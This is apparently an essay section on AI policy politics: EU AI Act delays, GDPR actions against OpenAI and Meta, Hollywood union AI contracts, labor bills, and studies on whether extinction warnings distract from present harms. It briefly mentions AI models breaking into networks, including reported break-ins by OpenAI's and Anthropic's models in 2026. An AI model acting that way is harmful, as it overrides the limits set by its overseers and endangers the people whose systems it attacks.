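In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. According to the European Commission's press release on the start of enforcement, the rules for high-risk uses moved to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. The amendment also added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

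The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, but the EU postponed the original core of the law, including protections for people whose job applications or exam results pass through an AI system. A reader of the 2021 proposal would have expected the reverse. The first draft served workers better than authors, yet workers must now wait longest, while officials can already enforce the rules for rightsholders and the public at risk from dangerous models.

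Timing may explain some of this, because the model rules had applied since August 2025 and most large developers had already signed the Code. There may also have been less to gain from lobbying against those rules, since a few dozen companies develop such models, while a great many use AI in hiring, lending or education.

### Whether the two sets of duties helped each other

The copyright and safety duties reinforced each other most in November 2023, when the three governments attacked the binding rules for general-purpose models that both duties depended on. Defending those rules meant defending both disclosure to authors and the testing of dangerous models. The creative industries had money at stake and could organize in support of the rules, which the future victims of a catastrophe could not do. This resembles Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, except that supporters of the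 two duties could want different rules, as long as those rules were in the same chapter of the law.

It is hard to establish how much this alliance contributed. Parliament had already voted for its position by a huge margin, and ChatGPT's success might have been enough to keep the safety duties in the bill. Those duties could probably have passed without the copyright ones. A copyright rule is less likely to have entered a product safety law if Parliament had not already been writing new rules for foundation models. On that reading, the fear of powerful AI helped authors more than their support helped the safety campaign.

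Since then the copyright and safety duties have competed in small ways. One office with 140 staff handles both, so checking lists of crawled domains takes staff time away from checking whether a model can break into a bank. When rightsholders threatened to abandon the Code, they showed that they would give up its safety chapter to get a better copyright chapter. The training-data summaries have not helped with safety either. A summary could in principle reveal that a developer had trained a model on pathogen research, but those the Dublin researchers read were too vague even for the authors they were meant to serve.

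Rightsholders are now seeking more from a different law. In a resolution of March 10, 2026, drafted by the German member Axel Voss, Parliament declared the existing framework insufficient and called for fair payment and easier licensing. The Commission replied that it would explore new measures on both and was studying a central registry where rightsholders could opt out of AI training. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) puts a possible legislative proposal in early 2027. Such a proposal would cover licenses, deepfakes and piracy, so the next AI law that the creative industries lobby for in Brussels may include no rules on dangerous models.

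## 2023: privacy regulators and Hollywood unions win the first limits

In 2023 an Italian regulator used a 2016 privacy law to force ChatGPT out of the country, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A month after the regulator acted, Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI, and the actors joined them in July. The regulator and the unions were among the first to make large companies accept binding limits on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound), though neither was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

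### Italy stops ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the emergency order. OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, and it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train a model. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it did not check users' ages. None of these grounds concerned what ChatGPT might help a dangerous user do.

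Two weeks later, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. By April 30, OpenAI had to start showing people a clear privacy notice before they signed up. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or its own "legitimate interest". It had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data. People could also ask it to correct false statements about them, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI immediately had to start requiring new users to state their age, and it had to add an age verification system by September 30. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

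ChatGPT came back on April 28. OpenAI had made more information available to Europeans and in some cases to people elsewhere, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, from Privacy Laws & Business, reported that OpenAI had also added an online opt-out form and applied its changes across Europe. One national regulator had changed the product for a continent in four weeks. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum, argues that OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily. Nobody can verify that, but the changes closely followed the regulator's list.

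### Consent, objection and erasure

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for everything it does with personal data. Two of them matter most for AI training. Consent means that the person agreed. Legitimate interest means that the company has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The Garante let OpenAI choose between the two, although *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) repeats the common belief that the GDPR requires explicit consent.

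The choice between consent and legitimate interest matters a great deal to a company with data on hundreds of millions of people. Consent limits it to the data of people who say yes, while legitimate interest lets it use the data of everyone who doesn't object. Rightsholders have a similar opt-out under EU copyright law.

Personal data is harder to erase from a trained model than from a customer database, because a model has no separate file on each person to delete. The company can remove someone's data from the training set, but the existing model keeps whatever it learned, so the company has to retrain it or block it from producing certain answers. Court orders can also prevent a company from erasing chat logs. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

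For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine under the GDPR is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €2 billion, compared with €1.5 billion under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. An order to stop processing personal data can cost a company more than either fine, because it loses the affected business until it complies.

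### Deleting a model

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Since 2019 it has sometimes made these companies delete both the data and the algorithms they built with it.

The clearest example is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The company promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and it used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC made it delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and the models it had trained on them. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected data from children without their parents'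 permission. The reasoning is that a company allowed to keep its models would keep most of what it gained by breaking the rules.

Model deletion is the privacy remedy that most resembles a safety recall. European regulators also have this power, at least in principle. A December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lets them order an unlawfully trained model erased if milder measures would not be enough.

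But regulators order deletion because of where the data came from. They could make a company destroy a harmless model trained on stolen photographs, and would have no reason to order the deletion of a dangerous one trained on licensed data. The FTC's early cases also involved small, specialized models. A company would resist far more if ordered to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and if it had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve little.

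### The fine that disappeared

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, had not properly informed people and had not notified the regulator of the March 2023 breach. It also found that OpenAI lacked adequate age verification and had not carried out the information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period.

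On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge ruled only on the first, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. The company set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the breach. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognized the subsidiary on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

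The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland its file on the continuing ones. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction between ended and continuing breaches. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted a final decision. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains that the court was concerned that a judge would otherwise have to examine the breaches just to decide which regulator could investigate them.

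*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by legal scholars, makes the best case against the ruling. The court never showed how Ireland could acquire authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any presence there. If Ireland has none, the article is right that no regulator in Europe can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. Any foreign company could then launch first, wait to see who investigates, and open an office in Dublin. PPC Land assumes that the Irish authority can take up the case, at least in principle. Other European regulators had already sent their files there after February 2024. The notice that replaced the decision online (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024) describes the decision's removal as temporary.

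The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches, and in May 2026 Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the beginning. But the judgment does show that fines are an unreliable deterrent. Only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. Large companies gain most from the one-stop shop because they can afford to open a European subsidiary and hire lawyers who know when to do it.

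### Pauses that worked better than fines

Regulators got more from companies by interrupting their work. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish DPC, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, Meta improved its notices and objection forms and added technical measures to remove identifying details.

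In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X, the social media company, from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary, this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI. Italy has blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek since early 2025 because the company did not engage with the GDPR's requirements. The order covers DeepSeek's service, but people can still download the weights of its open models and run them on their own machines.

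These cases are more relevant to catastrophic risk than the Italian fine is. A regulator delayed Meta's training run before it started, which almost no safety agency could have done in 2024, and it needed only doubts about Meta's right to the data. The law gave it no power to extend the pause on the grounds that the future model might be dangerous, and the improvements it got from Meta concerned posts and profiles.

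After Meta made those improvements, its opponents had trouble stopping it in court. A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction shortly before training was due to start on May 27, 2025. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on May 23, holding that Meta's plan complied with both the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considered the court's reasons important for any company that trains AI on customer data, and another firm, Freshfields (2025), found the ruling convincing. The ruling was preliminary and could not be appealed further, but PwC noted that the consumer organization could still bring full proceedings.

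A Dutch foundation then went to court in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein. In August 2025 the court rejected its request because it had waited too long after Meta's announcement in April. According to PPC Land (2025), the court nevertheless found that Meta's training took in data about children, because adults post about them. A child in a parent's photograph has no account and no practical way to object. People who can object may not know whether their objection worked. The Norwegian data protection authority considers it almost impossible to be sure, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

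American users have no such form. In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites linked to those accounts, including for training. Cole found that people in the UK and the EU could object through Meta's privacy pages, but the option disappeared for an account holder in the United States. Artists and small businesses protested. Meta postponed the change, removed the word "train", and then put the new terms on hold, as *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reported on November 5. The protests protected Americans for the time being but gave them no right to object to a later change.

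In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the legal question in the companies' favor by amending the GDPR to confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. People would keep their right to object. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. It would mostly write into law what the Garante had allowed and the Cologne court had accepted, so Meta would gain less from it than smaller developers who lack the resources for a year of negotiation with a regulator. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued that the GDPR raises European firms' data costs by about 20 percent relative to those of American firms.

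### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 screenwriters, struck for 148 days, from May 2 to September 27, 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days, from July 14 to November 9. Both unions were bargaining with an alliance of studios and streaming companies. Streaming pay mattered to them at least as much as AI, but AI became the issue outsiders remembered.

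The writers' contract limits AI without banning it. Under its central clause, text produced by generative AI is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers write, and an AI system is not a writer. These definitions determine pay. A studio normally pays less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, and a writer who adapts someone else's material may get a lesser credit and fewer rights to later income. Without the clause, a studio could have asked a chatbot for a poor first draft and hired a writer to "adapt" it at the lower rate. Under the contract, the writer gets the pay and credit of someone who started from scratch.

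The agreement also bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's permission. A studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. The studios agreed to meet the union at least twice a year to discuss their use of AI.

The two sides could not agree on the use of union members' scripts to train AI. The union only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law. The studios usually own the copyright in those scripts, so a writer who objects may have no property claim.

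### What the actors won

The actors' contract is mainly about digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of a person's face, body or voice. Its rules depend on how the studio made the replica.

| What the studio makes | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A replica made with the actor's participation during a job | The actor must agree to a reasonably specific description of the use | For use in the same production, pay for the days the actor would have worked; for other productions, a negotiated fee |
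| A replica made from existing footage or recordings | The actor must agree, with exceptions for uses such as parody and satire | A negotiated fee with no minimum |
| A replica of a background actor | The actor must agree, and the studio may not use replicas to avoid hiring the required number of background actors | Time spent being scanned counts as work |
| A synthetic performer who resembles no real person | None, unless the studio prompts the AI with a real actor's name and the result has that actor's recognizable facial features | The studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain |

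These terms protect actors whose faces are worth copying well, but they do much less for actors who might lose small parts to an AI-generated person. Producers don't need any individual's consent to use such a person and only have to notify the union and bargain with it. Some members opposed the contract for this reason, but 78 percent of those who voted approved it. The weakness became more visible in September 2025, when a production company promoted an AI-generated "actress", Tilly Norwood. SAG-AFTRA condemned the project and reminded producers of their duty to bargain.

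Both contracts apply only to certain jobs at the companies that signed. They leave out non-union productions, many writers of animation and reality television, and everyone outside the industry. But they include nearly everyone in the jobs they cover, because the studios generally agree that the people they hire must join the union or pay fees. Olson thought large unions needed this kind of compulsion.

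Amazon and Apple were among the employers, but the contracts bound them only as makers of films and series and put no conditions on the AI models they develop. The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026, and the actors' until June 30, so both unions had to bargain over the terms again in less than three years.

### Contracts after Hollywood

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers also went on strike over AI, in July 2024, and stayed out for almost eleven months. They won consent and disclosure rules like those in film, and the right to suspend consent for new uses of their digital replicas during a strike. Without that right, an employer with a good enough replica could keep producing a striking actor's lines, and the union would lose its main source of bargaining power.

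The Culinary Union's November 2023 contracts with Las Vegas hotels and casinos let employers introduce new technology, but employers must warn the union and pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 in severance for each year worked. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the actors' consent requirement is a property rule, while the casino workers' severance is a liability rule. A casino can replace a bartender who has worked there for ten years by paying $20,000, even if the bartender thinks that is too little.

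Most American workers have neither. In 2024 only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belonged to a union. Freelancers are worse off, because US antitrust law generally stops independent contractors from bargaining together over pay. They were also among the first to lose work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study of online job posts, which found that writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT appeared. Image generators had a similar effect, with posts for image creation falling 17 percent.

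### Laws for workers without a union

Unions have tried to extend some of these protections by law. With SAG-AFTRA's support, California passed a law in 2024 that makes certain digital-replica clauses unenforceable if they are vague about the intended use and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. This gives non-union performers part of what the strikers had won. The law was fairly easy to pass because it applied to a narrow group of contracts and the studios had already accepted similar terms.

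Bills that affected more employers met more resistance. California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required employers to tell workers about software that helps decide whom to hire, discipline or fire, and barred employers from relying on it alone to discipline or fire someone. The California Labor Federation backed the bill and business groups opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used innocuous tools.

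The objection has some force, because a shop that schedules shifts with an ordinary program might have had to notify its staff. Employees with no contract to protect them from automatic dismissal lost out. They may still get some of that protection through privacy law, since California's privacy agency had just completed regulations on automated decisions that also apply to employees. Wilson would have called SB 7 entrepreneurial politics, because it would have benefited many workers at the expense of a smaller, well-organized group of employers.

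In a national program published the same month, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, more training, and a voice for workers in research and development. It also called for copyright protection, which its members in film, music and journalism wanted. The federation could therefore campaign for authors and warehouse workers together, although royalties for training data would not help the warehouse workers.

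Other proposals would count the jobs lost to AI. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter on their AI-related layoffs, the jobs they had left unfilled because of AI, and the people they had hired or retrained. New York had already added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Both measures rely on the employer to say what caused a layoff. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for ordinary cost cutting, while one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy.

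Honest reports would still help governments plan retraining and unemployment benefits. They might also give a rough idea of how much ordinary work AI can do. But governments would learn almost nothing from them about AI's ability to design a pathogen, because that ability wouldn't show up in layoffs.

### Should AI safety take up the future of work?

Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers have concentrated on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks and neglected what AI does to people's livelihoods. They think the greatest immediate danger may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. Their remedies include better unemployment insurance, retraining, royalties for the people whose work trained the models, and rules for watermarking AI output. They also want workers to have more say in AI policy and researchers to work on AI with open data and open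 weights.

In the hospital example, none of this would have revealed that the model could break into the network, or delayed its release. Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing AI down but prefer to help society adapt, partly because development might move elsewhere. Open weights could make the attack easier, since an attacker with the weights can train away the safeguards. There are good reasons for the proposal's openness, such as competition with a few giant firms, but here the interests of workers and hospital patients may conflict.

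The paper considers the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risks because they have the highest stakes. One of its two answers is that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks, so these cannot be the field's only concern. That is true, but uncertainty about a catastrophe is not a reason to think it unlikely. People are also bad at forecasting labor markets, and the paper itself reports the view of economists who expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

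The other, more serious answer relies on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it breaks down. Inequality and mass unemployment could contribute to accumulative risks. Hazra and colleagues also cite Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people influence their societies partly by taking part in them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. If machines did the work and generated the state's revenue, that reason would be weaker, and people might lose control of their future even if no model attacked anyone.

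If this is how things go wrong, labor policy is relevant to catastrophe, though some policies are much more relevant than others. Severance pay, unemployment insurance and royalties compensate people for losing their place in the economy but give them no more power than before. Rules that keep people in charge of decisions, as SB 7 would have done for dismissals, do more to preserve their influence, but no union contract or labor bill described here does so on nearly the necessary scale. Job rules offer almost no protection against a sudden catastrophe caused by a model that can hack or help make weapons, unless they happen to slow investment in AI.

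The political case for an alliance is better than the technical one, because unions would bring members, money and lobbyists. In 2024, months after its film and television contract had taken effect, SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign a state safety bill for the most capable models. This is only one union and one bill, but the union was still interested in AI after winning terms for its own members.

Labor law could also directly address dangerous abilities by protecting AI companies' employees. A frontier developer's employees may learn that a model is dangerous long before any regulator does, and they are more likely to report it if the company cannot fire them for doing so. Hazra and colleagues do not include whistleblower protection among their recommendations.

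## From 2023: do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other harms or serve large companies?

In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. That same month, an open letter from researchers and executives asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No lab paused, but by November heads of government were discussing catastrophic risks from AI.

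### Safety becomes a public issue

The pause letter warned of propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of human control. Later appeals that year were narrower. On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models and revoke the license of any developer that broke its safety standards.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many academics. By Entman's definition of framing, the sentence was incomplete because it named a problem but no cause or particular remedy, which made it easy for the companies to sign. The public mostly agreed with it too, with 59 percent in favor and 26 percent against,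 according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent thought other priorities were more important, and many mentioned climate change.

In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test such models. The British institute recruited technical staff from the leading labs, and other countries copied it, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* These institutes may have done more for catastrophic-risk governance than any other development of 2023, because they gave governments their own staff to test models.

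### The charge of distraction

AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers, objected to the pause letter within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper together on the dangers of language models, replied that AI was already causing harm and that the harm came from the choices of companies, which exploited workers and took people's data. They objected partly because a story about a machine escaping human control can shift blame from the people who built and sold the machine to the machine itself.

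In June, the editors of *Nature* made the same complaint, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates extreme risks, quotes that line and a *Washington Post* piece that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

Vice President Kamala Harris made the same point more carefully in London on the first day of the summit. She described an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked whether these harms were not existential for the victims. But she wanted governments to address the full range of risks, and announced the American testing institute in the same speech.

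A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites this warning but considers the committee's alternative, a focus on near-term security, too narrow as well. It argues that both approaches neglect the global South, and that rich countries' fear of extinction drives investment whose burdens fall on poorer countries.

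Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have to show that it has some effect, and that this effect draws effort away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines this claim step by step. One version is that warnings of extinction make AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the pace of investment then frightened people. Even if the warnings did attract money, it would not follow that anyone stopped working on bias or deepfakes. The paper takes more seriously another version, in which the debate makes technology executives prominent and they then argue for regulating themselves.

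### Do stories about extinction reduce other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items differed in content but not tone.

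Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the stories had no effect, and the researchers raised it because they were testing many hypotheses.

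| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction stories | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

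Only one of the seven results points toward distraction. That effect is less than half a point on a ten-point scale, narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The stories did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

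This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for years, since the participants read five items and answered straight away.

### What surveys cannot show about legislatures

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the results leave open whether such warnings affect political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A person filling in a survey can worry about everything at once, but a legislature has limited committee hours and expert staff and can pass only so many bills.

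Public opinion may be the wrong place to look for evidence of crowding out. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 US policy questions and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. On subjects that voters rank low, such as AI, officials and organized interests have even more room to decide. If warnings of extinction persuaded a few dozen officials to work on pathogens and not on hiring software, a survey of the public would not detect it.

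The laws themselves are better evidence, and they covered both catastrophic risks and other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy. Parliament's additions to the EU AI Act included duties on both copyright and safety. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* notes that people in both camps supported the order and the Act. In 2023, the fear of catastrophe seems to have helped bring other concerns into law.

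In 2026 the EU decided to delay the protections for job applicants but not the duties for the most capable models. The critics would have predicted this, but lobbying by employers could explain it equally well. Nobody can observe which laws legislators would have passed if they had never heard warnings of extinction.

### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture means rules, or the officials who enforce them, end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. Some people who accuse safety advocates of it say large companies spread fear to get heavy regulation, while others say the companies talk about safety to avoid regulation.

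Licensing shows how heavy regulation could help a large company. Suppose a license costs $5 million per model in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. If the license also forbade developers to publish a model's weights, the largest companies would no longer face competitors who give their models away. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would have this effect. Meta was the largest American publisher of open models, so it had a commercial interest in opposing such rules.

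David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, revived the accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for the wave of state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law the company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a fair answer about start-ups, but a company with a reputation for caution may still gain when its large rivals have to be cautious too.

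The opposite complaint has more evidence behind it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use protective technology to influence the law. One example is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Companies argue that detailed laws would be premature because the science of evaluation is young. In the meantime, they voluntarily commit to adding safeguards if a test reveals a certain ability. Since they also design and run most of the tests, officials come to depend on them as the technical authority. OpenAI described these practices as "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei made the same argument in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm.

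Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are useless. Companies can also use other framings in the same way. Google, for example, told EU officials that its privacy technology would make it hard to give them direct access to datasets. Earlier research they cite makes a similar case about "ethical AI", which companies promoted after the 2018 scandals as an alternative to strict rules. Critics who want less talk of extinction and more of ethics would therefore face the same problem.

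Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which questions come up. They mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

Safety advocates reply that if the industry had wanted heavy regulation, it would have lobbied for it. A Transformer article, whose author identifies with the safety camp, lists companies that lobbied against it. Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI and IBM about ten, and Politico reported that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules. OpenAI called for licenses in Washington after lobbying to weaken the AI Act in Brussels. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, and in May 2025 he told another Senate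 committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

On this record, safety talk has so far helped large companies more by supporting the case for self-regulation than by producing rules that hurt competitors. The difference matters for preventing catastrophe because a licensing agency that protected incumbents could still refuse to license a dangerous model, whereas a developer can drop a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

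The advocates' other reply is that people who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction face the same opponent. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, urged governments to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks", so companies can also call warnings of catastrophe a distraction. Meta probably wanted the two camps to fight each other, according to Transformer. A common opponent is a good reason for the camps to defend a law together, but it doesn't make them agree on what the law should require, as the separate complaints about the EU's draft Code of Practice showed.

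### Which harms move people to act

Agreeing with a sentence about extinction takes no effort, but campaigners need people who will act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average.

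Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, with the most support from Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues believe the risk of extinction is real, but think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. The better result for weapons suggests that abstraction is a large part of the difficulty, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is also a catastrophic risk. But the method ranks messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all of them work.

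In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, gives the scores on the trial's index: environmental harm 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behavior as well as intentions. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

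Messages about jobs did much worse in Britain than in the United States, partly because the American researchers had not tested a message about the environment. Their focus groups suggest another reason. People cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw the danger to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People can more easily get angry at a data center that uses their town's water, and the town council can refuse permission for it.

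Both studies agree about extinction, but their participants were members of the general public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. The message may therefore work in an hour's conversation with a legislator even if it fails as a slogan. These public statements of support have not been enough to keep Britain's AI bill from stalling.

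Both studies also predate the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that came to light in July 2026. If people ignored loss of control because nothing like it had happened, the results could be different now.

### Should safety advocates join a broad coalition?

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to campaign with artists, workers, parents and opponents of data centers. Those in favor point first to their own small numbers. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London against the dangers of AI. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a report by one of the organizers, calls it the largest protest of its kind and says that half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group that opposes AI's existing harms. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The difference in numbers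 is large, even though signing a petition is easier than marching.

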